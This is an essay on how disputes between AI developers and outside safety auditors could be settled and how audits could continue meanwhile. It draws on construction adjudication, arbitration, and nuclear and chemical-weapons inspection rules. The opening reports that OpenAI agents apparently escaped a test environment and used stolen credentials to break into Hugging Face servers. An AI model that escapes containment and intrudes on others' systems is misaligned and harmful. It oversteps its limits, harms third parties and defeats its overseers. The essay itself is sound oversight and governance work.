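In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. OpenAI later dismissed him together with Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni, who worked on testing models for misalignment.

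OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

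Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior staff supported this work and Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case had little to do with auditors. They wrote that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove access to an executive's inbox, and that Wang reported the mistake within minutes.

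The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the rules and the messages. Korbak may have sent METR something that any sensible policy would forbid, so the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punishes people for helping auditors. But they can discourage staff from talking to auditors even if OpenAI was right about all three. Employees who are unsure what they may share will tend to tell auditors less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is a reasonable request whichever account is true.

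OpenAI's list of employees approved to speak to Apollo makes it clearer who may talk to the auditor. Employees on the list are protected because they can show that these conversations are part of their work, but the list does much less for everyone else. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

With a good channel, approved staff would have written rules on what they can share without asking. An employee who is unsure about a document could ask the contact person and get an answer within a day, and a refusal would be escalated like any other access dispute. If OpenAI later decided that the rules had allowed staff to share too much, it should change the rules and not penalize anyone who had followed them in good faith.

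Employees who don't trust their managers need another way to reach the auditor, and Sarbanes-Oxley provides a model. It requires every audit committee to have a procedure for employees to raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. OpenAI's committee could do the same for embedded assessments and pass relevant concerns to the auditor. An engineer who thought a log was misleading could then report it without going through a manager. Anonymous messages might contain secrets, but they would go to directors who are already entitled to see them, and OpenAI should prefer that to a leak to the press.

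## Mediation, expert determination, adjudication and arbitration

OpenAI's escalation path ends with directors who are on one side of the dispute. An outside third party has no such stake, and industries such as construction have used neutral third parties for decades to settle disputes while work continues.

No AI audit agreement is publicly known to provide for a neutral third party to resolve disputes. Neither the terms that Transluce describes nor those for Apollo and METR that Mowshowitz quotes mention one. The full contracts are not public, and they may include the standard clause, found in many commercial contracts, that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator. But such a clause is usually meant to let one side sue after the other has broken the contract, which doesn't help an auditor who needs a log during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration and mediation,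 but this is still only a proposal.

### Four ways to use a neutral

An outside neutral can help in four main ways, which differ most in whether the result binds and who can change it.

| | Who decides | What question | How long | Does it bind? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The two sides, with a mediator's help | Any, including those with no legal answer | Often a day or two of meetings | Only if both sides sign a settlement | A court, as with any contract |
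| Expert determination | A specialist | One defined technical question | Days or weeks, as the contract provides | Yes, finally | A court, on narrow grounds such as fraud or departing from the instructions |
| Adjudication | A neutral, often an engineer, surveyor or lawyer | Any dispute under the contract | 28 days in UK construction, with extensions | Yes, for the time being | A court or arbitral tribunal, which can decide the whole dispute afresh |
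| Arbitration | One arbitrator or a panel of three | Any dispute the two sides agreed to send | Often a year or more | Yes, finally | A court, mainly for lack of authority or serious unfairness |

A mediator can talk to each side in private and find out what it needs, but can't order either side to do anything. In a dispute over a log, the developer may care only about protecting a trade secret on a few pages, while the auditor may need only the entries from the hour when a monitor stopped working. A judge who had to rule on whether the log was in scope might never learn this.

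JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues for mediation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neutral experts could hold joint technical sessions with the two companies and produce an account of events that both trust, without publishing proprietary details. The companies could also agree on how to test models and warn each other in future, which a court awarding damages would not normally arrange. JAMS sells mediation and arbitration, and it offers no results from actual cases to support its argument. It concedes that mediation can't replace a forensic investigation or a regulator's ruling when the facts must be established publicly and authoritatively.

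That concession matters even more in an audit, because outsiders rely on the auditor for that kind of answer. The two sides can mediate over who reads a log and in which room, but they should not mediate over the finding itself, because readers could not rely on a failure rate that the auditor and developer had negotiated. Mediation also needs a short deadline, because a developer that gains from delay can attend every meeting without agreeing to anything.

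In expert determination, the contract has to define the question carefully. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade*, a 2001 English case, the buyer and seller of a cargo of gasoil had agreed that an inspector's measurements would be final, and had named the method for measuring density. The inspector used a different, more accurate method. The Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties because the inspector had not followed the instructions. An AI audit contract would therefore have to specify the model version, the settings, the test questions and the number of runs. It should also let the expert choose a substitute if the specified method does not work, because testing methods for AI change quickly.

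### Boards appointed in advance, and final offers

Most of these procedures start with a delay while the two sides find a neutral third party. A standing dispute board avoids this delay. The parties appoint one or three people at the start of a project, and the board follows the work through documents and regular visits. When a dispute arises, its members already know the project and can often give an informal opinion before positions harden. The parties pay for the board even if they never have a dispute.

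An AI developer could also vet the board's members before the audit, so the members can read sensitive logs on the day a dispute begins. OpenAI has four outside assessors, and one board could handle disputes with all four.

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of the two without changing it. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since 1974. An ordinary arbitrator may split the difference, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate. When the arbitrator can only pick one proposal, an extreme one is likely to lose.

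The two sides' proposals still don't converge. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill worked out the best strategies in 1983. Suppose an auditor and a developer disagree about how many weeks of activity logs the auditor may read, and the neutral will choose the proposal closer to the neutral's own preferred figure. Neither side knows that figure, but both expect it to be around 12 weeks, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 weeks. If each side cares only about the average result, the best proposals are √(2π), or about 2.5, standard deviations apart, so the gap is wider when the neutral is less predictable. In this example, the developer should offer about 8 weeks and the auditor should ask for about 16.

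Final offers therefore suit disputes over a quantity or a package of conditions, where any answer within a range is tolerable, but not disputes over facts. If the auditor reports a failure rate of 12%, the developer claims 1% and the truth is 6%, the neutral would have to endorse a number that both sides' evidence shows to be wrong.

### Twenty-eight days in construction

Building contractors depend on clients for money much as auditors depend on developers for evidence, and a contractor that has to wait two years for a judgment may go bankrupt first. According to i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law*, standard British sub-contracts began in the 1970s to provide for an adjudicator, who made a temporary decision about what the main contractor owed until an arbitrator could make a final one. Parliament made adjudication a right in the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996.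 The law firm Fenwick Elliott calls the provision an experiment because no earlier statute had provided for adjudication in commercial disputes.

Section 108 of the Act, in *Part II Construction contracts*, lets either side give notice of a dispute "at any time". The contract must set a timetable for appointing the adjudicator and referring the dispute to them, with the aim of doing both within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The side that brought the dispute can allow up to 14 more days, and both sides must agree to anything longer, so the side resisting the claim can't extend the deadline on its own.

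The adjudicator must be impartial but can investigate the facts and the law without waiting for the two sides to produce evidence. The adjudicator is not liable for mistakes made in good faith. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute.

A contractor's client can't avoid these terms by leaving them out of the contract. If a contract doesn't meet the requirements, the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* (1998) supplies a complete set of rules instead. Under those rules, if a party doesn't answer an adjudicator's request for documents, the adjudicator can draw inferences from that and still decide the dispute.

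The procedure would have achieved little if the loser could refuse to pay until a court had reheard the case. A judge settled whether the loser could do so in February 1999, in *Macob v Morrison*, the first enforcement case under the Act. An adjudicator had ordered Morrison, a main contractor, to pay its sub-contractor Macob about £302,000. Morrison argued that the adjudicator had acted unfairly, that an unfair decision was not a decision, and that an arbitrator should rule on this before Morrison had to pay.

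Mr Justice Dyson ordered Morrison to pay. Lawyers sum up the rule behind his order as "pay now, argue later". He reasoned that Parliament had wanted a fast, provisional answer, and that letting the loser avoid payment by disputing a decision's validity would defeat that purpose. He accepted that many people would call the timetable unreasonably tight and "likely to result in injustice", but held that Parliament must have known this when it passed the Act.

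The courts have enforced adjudicators' decisions that were plainly wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* in 2000, an adjudicator mistakenly included money that the contract allowed the main contractor to hold back until later. The Court of Appeal still treated the decision as binding, because the adjudicator had answered the question that the parties had referred, though incorrectly. Courts do refuse to enforce a decision if the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or the procedure was seriously unfair.

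### How well adjudication works

Adjudication is now routine in the UK. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024), a survey published by King's College London with the Adjudication Society, reports that 2,264 disputes were referred to the ten participating bodies that nominate adjudicators between May 2023 and April 2024. That was a record, 9% more than the year before. The barrister Boulding (2023) had expected adjudicators to handle fairly simple disputes, but they now also decide complicated and valuable ones.

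Adjudications usually take somewhat longer than 28 days. Nazzini and Godhe also received answers from 166 people who work in adjudication. Of these respondents, 16% said a case typically took 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and 32% said more than 42. Complexity was the main cause of long cases according to 60% of respondents, while 24% named the parties' behaviour, so the deadline limits stalling but does not eliminate it.

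An adjudicator costs a small fraction of what an AI audit does. The median answer for an adjudicator's typical total fee was between £12,001 and £14,000, excluding lawyers' fees, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a level 1 audit costs $300,000 or more. Seven of the ten nominating bodies also offer a simpler procedure for small claims, and almost a fifth of the disputes referred to them used it.

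Few losers seem to take the dispute further. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said none of the adjudicated disputes had gone on to a court or arbitrator in the past year, and another 18% said fewer than 5% had. Many respondents earn their living from adjudication, and a loser may give up because a lawsuit costs too much, not because the decision was right. An audit would still benefit, because the two sides would stop arguing and get on with the work.

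The court record is also encouraging. Between October 2011 and 2024, the Technology and Construction Court, which handles most of these cases in England and Wales, gave 219 reported judgments on enforcing adjudicators' decisions. It fully enforced 77%, partly enforced 3% and refused to enforce 20%. The court refused to enforce some or all of the decision in 15% of cases because the adjudicator lacked authority, and in 10% because the procedure was unfair.

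The share of all decisions that hold up is probably higher than 77%, because losers without a good objection have less reason to fight in court. The reported judgments also leave out many claims. The law firm Beale & Co notes that the London court transferred 56 enforcement cases to other courts in the year to September 2025, about three times the yearly average of reported judgments.

The most common type of claim, named by 63% of those surveyed, is the "smash and grab". Under UK construction law, a client that thinks an invoice is too high must send a notice saying so by a fixed date. If it misses the date, the contractor can claim the full amount. The adjudicator only needs to check whether the notice arrived in time, which is much easier than valuing the work. The client can dispute the true value only after it has paid.

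An AI audit contract could similarly require a developer that missed the deadline for objecting to a request to give access before arguing about scope. But a wrong decision about access is harder to reverse than one about payment, because an auditor can't forget a trade secret the way a contractor can return money. An adjudicator in an AI audit should therefore be more cautious about ordering full disclosure than about ordering payment, and should usually start with a limited form of access, such as reading in a secure room. An order to publish would be even riskier, because the information couldn't be made secret again.

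The UK Act covers only construction, so the parties to an AI audit would have to write adjudication into their contract, as British builders did in the 1970s. A court could treat a refusal to comply with the adjudicator's decision as a breach of contract. But it might not enforce the decision against an AI developer as quickly as it did against Morrison, because no statute or line of cases requires judges to enforce the decision first and hear the argument later.

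### International boards and emergency arbitrators

The standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, provide for adjudication without such support. Builders use them for large projects around the world. A dispute board has 84 days to decide, and both sides must comply with the decision immediately. If neither side objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final. This deadline for objections would be useful in AI audits because it forces the losing side to either object promptly or accept the decision.

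In November 2008, a dispute board under a FIDIC contract ordered Indonesia's state gas company to pay a pipeline contractor about $17 million. The company objected and didn't pay. The contractor went to arbitration and then to the courts in Singapore, where it lost at first because of how it had brought the claim. In May 2015, more than six years after the board's decision, the Court of Appeal upheld the contractor's right to be paid before the dispute was finally resolved. FIDIC has since rewritten the clause to make enforcement easier.

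The 84 days are also too long for most AI audits, since Transluce's whole pilot took half that time. But FIDIC's boards often decide large claims with thousands of documents. A board that had followed an AI audit from the start should need far less time to decide a dispute over one log.

Under the arbitration rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a party that can't wait for a full tribunal can ask for an emergency arbitrator. The ICC normally appoints one within two days, and the arbitrator must make an order within 15 days of receiving the file. The application costs $40,000. The party must also start a full arbitration, normally within ten days of applying, and the tribunal can later change or cancel the order.

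In 2019, an ICC commission examined the first 80 applications for emergency arbitration and found that arbitrators had granted the request in full or in part in 23 of them (29%). Some of the other 57 applicants withdrew or settled, but the figure should still discourage auditors from treating emergency arbitration as a routine way to get evidence. An emergency arbitrator usually considers whether waiting would cause harm that a later award couldn't repair, and doesn't make the final decision about who is right.

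That question fits cases where a developer is about to delete logs or retire a model version. An order to keep them puts little burden on the developer and reveals nothing. An order to show them to the auditor is harder to justify as a temporary measure, because it may give the auditor everything it asked for.

### Safety inspections in Bangladesh

The closest precedent for adding arbitration to private safety inspections comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had inspected factories in the building for Western brands without preventing the disaster. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year agreement that more than 200 companies eventually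 joined.

Independent engineers inspected around 1,600 factories that supplied the brands. They had two weeks to write each report and share it with the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands. The engineers then had to publish it, with any repair plan, within six weeks of the inspection, and they didn't need anyone's agreement to do so. If they found a severe and immediate danger, they told everyone concerned at once.

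A factory that failed to make repairs got warnings first. If it still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it, and more than a hundred factories lost the brands' business this way. The brands also had to press their suppliers to make the repairs on time, and they had to agree to commercial terms that let the factories afford them.

A dispute about whether a brand had met these duties went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

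The unions brought two cases, one in July 2016 and one in October, each against a global fashion brand whose name stayed confidential. They argued that the brands had not made suppliers repair dangerous factories by the deadlines and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and the same three arbitrators heard them.

The brands objected that the steering committee had never decided the complaints, so there was no decision to appeal. The tribunal rejected this argument, but only in September 2017, 14 months after the first case began. One brand settled that December on confidential terms, after about 17 months. The other settled in January 2018, after about 15 months, and agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories. The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand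 had broken the agreement.

The unions would probably not have obtained that money without the power to force the brands into arbitration. But the cases were so slow that a six-week AI audit would have ended a year before the tribunal decided it could hear the claim. The brands' objection also exposed a gap in the drafting that an AI contract could easily avoid. The contract should treat a committee's deadlock or missed deadline as a refusal of the request, so that the dispute can move to the next step.

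The Accord could tolerate slow arbitration because its inspections didn't depend on it. Engineers kept inspecting factories and publishing reports during the 17 months, and the arbitrators dealt only with whether the brands had kept their promises, not whether a wall was cracked. The Accord also gave the unions, which represented the people at risk, the right to bring a claim. An AI audit contract normally has only two parties, and the auditor may be reluctant to start a case against its client.

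### Choosing a neutral for an AI dispute

Expert determination suits disputes that rerunning a test would settle, such as the one over the 500 cyberattack requests, some of which were sent with the safety filter off. The two sides could ask an engineer to rerun all 500 with the filter on and report how many got through. The engineer could finish in a few days, and both sides would have to accept the number. The auditor would still decide how the number affects its conclusion.

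An adjudicator is better suited to disputes about what a contract means. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI over "one part of one model's training", in Meinke's words, is largely about what access the two sides had agreed and when OpenAI had to provide it. An adjudicator with legal training and a technical adviser could read the agreement and the correspondence, then decide whether OpenAI had to provide more access or had already done what it agreed to do. Apollo could then plan the rest of its four months.

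The UK timetable would be too slow even here. Seven days to appoint an adjudicator and 28 to decide would take more than a quarter of Apollo's pilot and 35 of the 42 days in Transluce's. An AI audit contract could give the adjudicator five working days to decide a question about scope if the two sides had made the appointment before the audit. Nobody has tested a deadline that short in an AI audit, but the adjudicator would have only a few clauses and emails to read, whereas a construction adjudicator may have to value months of building work.

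Mediation is most useful for disputes about the practical conditions of access, such as which staff the auditor may question and whether it can search the company's internal messages. The contract may not cover these questions, and the two sides must keep working in the same building. The mediator should have two days at most, and the adjudicator's deadline should run during mediation. Otherwise a developer could add two days to every dispute by asking for mediation first.

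Full arbitration suits claims that can wait until the audit is over, such as an auditor's claim that the developer ended the contract early to stop a report, or a developer's claim that the auditor leaked its secrets. Either claim could lead to a large award, and the decision will be final, so the slower hearing is worthwhile.

A contested judgement about risk may suit none of these procedures. For example, an auditor might think that 20 bad transcripts in a million make a model too dangerous to release, while the developer disagrees. An adjudicator would have no contract term to interpret. An expert could give an answer, but if it were binding, it would replace the opinion of an auditor who had spent weeks with the evidence. It would be better to ask the expert for a non-binding opinion and print it in the report beside the auditor's and developer's views.

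A neutral can still decide part of such a dispute if the developer has committed to a specific standard. For example, if its safety policy forbids release when more than 10 transcripts in a million show a certain behaviour, an expert can count those transcripts and an adjudicator can decide whether the policy applies to the model. If the policy requires only that risks be "acceptable", a neutral has no specific standard to measure the model against.

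## Continuing the audit while a dispute is open

Even if an adjudicator rules within five days, the auditor could spend those days waiting for the disputed log. Three terms in the contract determine whether that happens. The first makes disputes non-suspensive, meaning that the contested duty stays in force until somebody rules, so a developer that objects to showing a log has to show it in the meantime. The second sets a deadline for the ruling. The third is a default rule that sets what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling.

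Each term depends on the other two. Without a deadline, a developer might have to keep a log open for the whole audit because of a request that nobody has reviewed. Without a default rule, nothing happens when a slow decision-maker misses the deadline. The default rule also needs a deadline to trigger it.

### Two days with the log or thirty

Suppose an audit has 30 days left when the developer refuses to show the auditor a log. The auditor could take the dispute to a neutral outsider, who needs 28 days and would side with the auditor nine times in ten. Or it could take the dispute to a committee of the developer's board, which needs 6 days and would side with the auditor half the time.

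Suppose a ruling takes d days and the auditor wins with probability p. If the developer can withhold the log until the ruling, the auditor has it for an average of p × (30 − d) days. If the developer must provide the log while the dispute is open, the average is d + p × (30 − d) days.

| Who decides | Developer withholds the log until the ruling | Auditor reads the log until the ruling |
|---|---|---|
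| Outside neutral, 28 days | 1.8 days | 29.8 days |
| Board committee, 6 days | 12 days | 18 days |

If the developer can withhold the log, the auditor does far better with the committee, and would still do better with it as long as the committee had at least a 7.5% chance of siding with the auditor. Choosing the right forum saves the auditor about 10 or 12 days, depending on the column. Requiring the developer to hand over the log while the dispute is open saves 28 days if the neutral decides. The figures are invented, and a committee that never ruled against the company would be useless however quickly it decided, but a fair forum can't make up for a long wait without the evidence.

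The rule for handling the log while a dispute is open also affects which requests the developer contests. If the developer can keep the log until the ruling, it can gain four weeks by sending a letter, even when it expects to lose. If the auditor can read the log in the meantime, objecting gains no time, so the developer has reason to object only when it thinks it can win. The developer will also want a quick ruling. The auditor then benefits from delay, so the deadline has to bind whoever decides the dispute as well as the developer.

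Weapons inspectors have worked with such rules for decades, and the governments they inspect can refuse more easily than any company can.

### Nuclear inspections during a dispute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets either side take most disputes about the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. If either step takes more than 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose instead. Appointing all three can therefore take two months or more, and they have no deadline for their ruling.

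Paragraph 18 stops a state from using that time to keep inspectors out. If the agency's Board of Governors decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that it has not diverted material, the Board can call on the state to act at once, "irrespective of" any dispute procedure under way. The state can still argue about what the agreement means, but it must act without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

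States have still defied the IAEA Board. In February 1993, the Board called access to two sites in North Korea essential and urgent. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company in a voluntary audit could similarly end the contract.

In the current case, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. A year later the Board adopted *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board repeated the wording of paragraph 18 without citing it and told Iran to provide information and access "without delay".

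Iran responded by denying inspectors access to all nuclear facilities, according to a joint statement by the UK, France, Germany and the United States (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In mid-November inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites, according to Murphy (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

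No AI developer has that excuse, so Iran is a poor guide to how a company would behave. But the case shows two gaps that an audit contract could also have. First, there is no automatic consequence when a state ignores a call under paragraph 18. Second, the Board had no deadline for its own next step. The IAEA's statute obliged the Board to report the breach of June 2025 to the Security Council, but the referral took almost 15 months, and the joint statement lists meeting after meeting at which the Board put it off.

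A contract can close both gaps with a consequence that takes effect without a vote. If the developer hasn't given access to the log by the deadline, the claim that depends on it could lose its audited status that day.

### Twenty-four days in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six world powers and the European Union, annexed to *UNSC Res 2231* (2015), had a tighter timetable. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site in Iran, it first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran could propose another way to settle the concern, and the two sides had 14 days from the request to reach a satisfactory arrangement.

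After that, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants had up to 7 days to advise, by consensus or by at least five votes, on what Iran should do. Iran then had 3 days to do it. The three periods add up to 24 days.

Critics objected that this procedure gave inspectors far less access than they had expected. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts it with the outline published that April, which had simply required Iran to let the agency investigate suspicious sites. Supporters replied that uranium leaves traces that nobody can reliably clean up in 24 days. That argument would not apply to an AI audit, because a developer can delete a log in a second and leave no trace that an outsider could find.

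The timetable had other weaknesses. The 24 days did not start until the agency formally requested access, and the clarification stage before that had no time limit. As the Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted, the Commission's role was to "advise" on the necessary means. The deal did not say what would happen if fewer than five members agreed, so a deadlock would have left Iran with no advice to carry out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly five votes, so when the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four could no longer reach five votes alone.

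No request is publicly known to have gone through all 24 days. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites under a separate protocol, Iran refused, and the two sides did not agree on access until late August. The faster 24-day procedure was formally available throughout those seven months.

Another part of the same deal had a much stronger default rule. Any of the other states in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The UN's old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so deadlock favoured the side that complained. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. The default rule worked as its drafters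 intended, but it did not get the inspectors back into the bombed sites, because Iran was willing to endure the sanctions.

### Twelve hours to stop a chemical weapons inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

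Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so, and neither the accusing nor the accused state may vote. If the Council is divided or slow, the inspection goes ahead. The Council keeps the case under review, but its deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process".

The rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* prevent the inspected state from gaining time once the team has landed. If the two sides still disagree about the site's boundary 72 hours after the inspectors reach it, the inspected state's boundary applies. But that boundary must contain the whole area the accuser asked for, so the state can't use it to shrink the inspection. While the dispute continues, the inspectors can take air and soil samples around the edge and record the vehicles that leave.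 The state must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Inside the site, the state can protect its secrets through "managed access", the convention's term for measures such as covering equipment or admitting only individual inspectors to a sensitive room. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden doesn't violate the convention. In their final report, the inspectors assess how much access and cooperation they got. The Council then considers whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection, and whether that state should pay some of the cost.

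The challenge inspection procedure is the best drafted of the inspection rules, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. States have instead requested other kinds of mission, including ones in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They have also used a slower procedure in the same article, which gives the accused state 10 days to answer a request for clarification. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and others filed such a request in March 2026.

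The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but we can't tell from 28 years without a request. The procedure probably goes unused because only a state can start it, and doing so means publicly accusing another government. The accuser risks retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. An AI auditor asks for logs every day, so a rule that access continues during a dispute could be part of its routine work. The auditor should not have to allege misconduct first for the rule to apply.

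Twelve hours' notice also doesn't help if inspectors are delayed entering the country. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter, and only three quarters of states had issued or promised the two-year visas the convention requires, or did not require visas. An AI audit can be delayed in the same way if auditors lack laptops, accounts or approval for their staff. OpenAI has agreed to supply Transluce with devices on its premises and to approve Transluce's embedded staff before the pilot starts, which removes one common source of delay.

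### Keeping a hold in force during an appeal

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes applying the same idea inside an AI company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and the three researchers worry that the staff responsible no longer understand it. They want auditors to pick a piece of research and question the people behind it, as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the team fails. The company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem.

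The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new one would give the team time to study. If the original meeting has not taken place by the deadline, the auditors mark the work "Unable to Assess", and the company must treat the team as having failed until the meeting happens. This gives a developer that wants to release its product a strong reason to schedule the meeting promptly.

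Bodkin and colleagues set no deadline for the board's ruling. A mistaken finding of failure could delay a release for weeks, and the board would lose nothing by being slow. The omission matters more here than in a dispute over a log, because pausing a release can cost the company far more than an auditor's visit to a reading room. The board should have at most a few working days to rule. The company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce the pause, and the auditors would only monitor them. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not bind the company to any pause.

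### What a ruling costs a short audit

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and Apollo's lasts four months. The dispute procedures that other industries and governments use would take up a much larger share of Transluce's pilot than of Apollo's.

| Procedure | Days | Share of six weeks | Share of four months | Last day to start it in a six-week audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection, from notice to access | 5, if the team arrives at once | 12% | 4% | Day 37 |
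| Adjudication in five working days | 7 | 17% | 6% | Day 35 |
| Access under the Iran deal | 24 | 57% | 20% | Day 18 |
| UK construction adjudication | 28 | 67% | 23% | Day 14 |
| FIDIC dispute board | 84 | 200% | 69% | None |

The last column shows when a dispute has to begin for the ruling to arrive by the final day of the audit. With a 28-day ruling, a developer could refuse anything the auditor requested after the second week, knowing that the audit would end before the ruling arrived. An 84-day ruling would come six weeks after Transluce's audit ended, even if the dispute began on the first morning. A ruling on the final day would also be too late to be of much use, because the auditor needs time to read the evidence, ask questions about it and write up the findings.

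Apollo could wait 28 days for one ruling, but three disputes heard one after another would take 84 of its 122 days. A contract should let a neutral party hear related requests together, and should not let the developer insist on finishing one dispute before starting the next.

The damage also depends on how much of the work needs the missing evidence. Apollo loses 24 person-weeks if a 28-day wait stops its whole team of six, but only four if it stops one person and the others have plenty to do. An auditor can therefore reduce the working time lost to a dispute even when it can't shorten the dispute.

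### Working around the disputed evidence

The simplest method is to do the undisputed parts first. Transluce's staff will have OpenAI's internal evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents to review, and can spend the week on those if OpenAI contests a request for one more evaluation. This works best if the auditor asks for the most sensitive items on the first day, when it has the most other work to do and the most time left for a ruling. It stops working near the end, when the remaining conclusions all depend on the same disputed log.

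The developer should also preserve the disputed evidence from the moment the auditor requests it. Companies delete logs on a schedule and retire old model versions, usually to save money or protect privacy. Under the chemical weapons rules, an inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave a site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, before the dispute over the site's boundary is settled. A developer could likewise stop deleting the disputed log, save a copy of the model with its settings, and give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal the file's contents.

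A hash proves only that the log has not changed since someone computed the hash. It can't show that the log was complete before then, so the developer should compute the hash within hours of the request.

If the audit still runs out of time because of a dispute, the contract can extend it by the days lost. The extension should be automatic, because negotiating for more time would be a second dispute. It should cover only the work that the dispute held up, or an auditor could use one missing file to get an extra month on the premises. The side that loses the dispute could pay for the extension.

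Extensions remove much of the incentive to stall, but the auditor's specialists may have other commitments. When a model release is planned, an extension helps only if the release also waits or the developer agrees not to present the affected claim as audited. Extensions suit audits of training practices, such as Apollo's, better than pre-release checks.

### Provisional access for a few people

These methods let the auditor keep working, but they don't let any auditor see the log. Under provisional access, a small number of auditors see the evidence in a restricted form while the developer's objection stays open, until the neutral party decides the dispute. The rules on managed access suggest several ways to do this.

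| In a chemical weapons inspection | In an AI audit |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover equipment | Mask code, names and customer data that have no bearing on the question |
| Test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Run the auditor's query on the log and release only a yes or a no |
| Let inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random | Let the auditor choose a share of the transcripts at random |
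| Admit only individual inspectors | Let one or two cleared auditors read the log in a secure room |

The right way to check transcripts depends on the question. If 1% of transcripts show a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the claim is that something never happened, and one transcript in 10,000 disproves it, the same sample has only about a 3% chance of finding one. A query over every transcript would suit that claim better, as long as an auditor can watch it run and confirm that it covers the real log.

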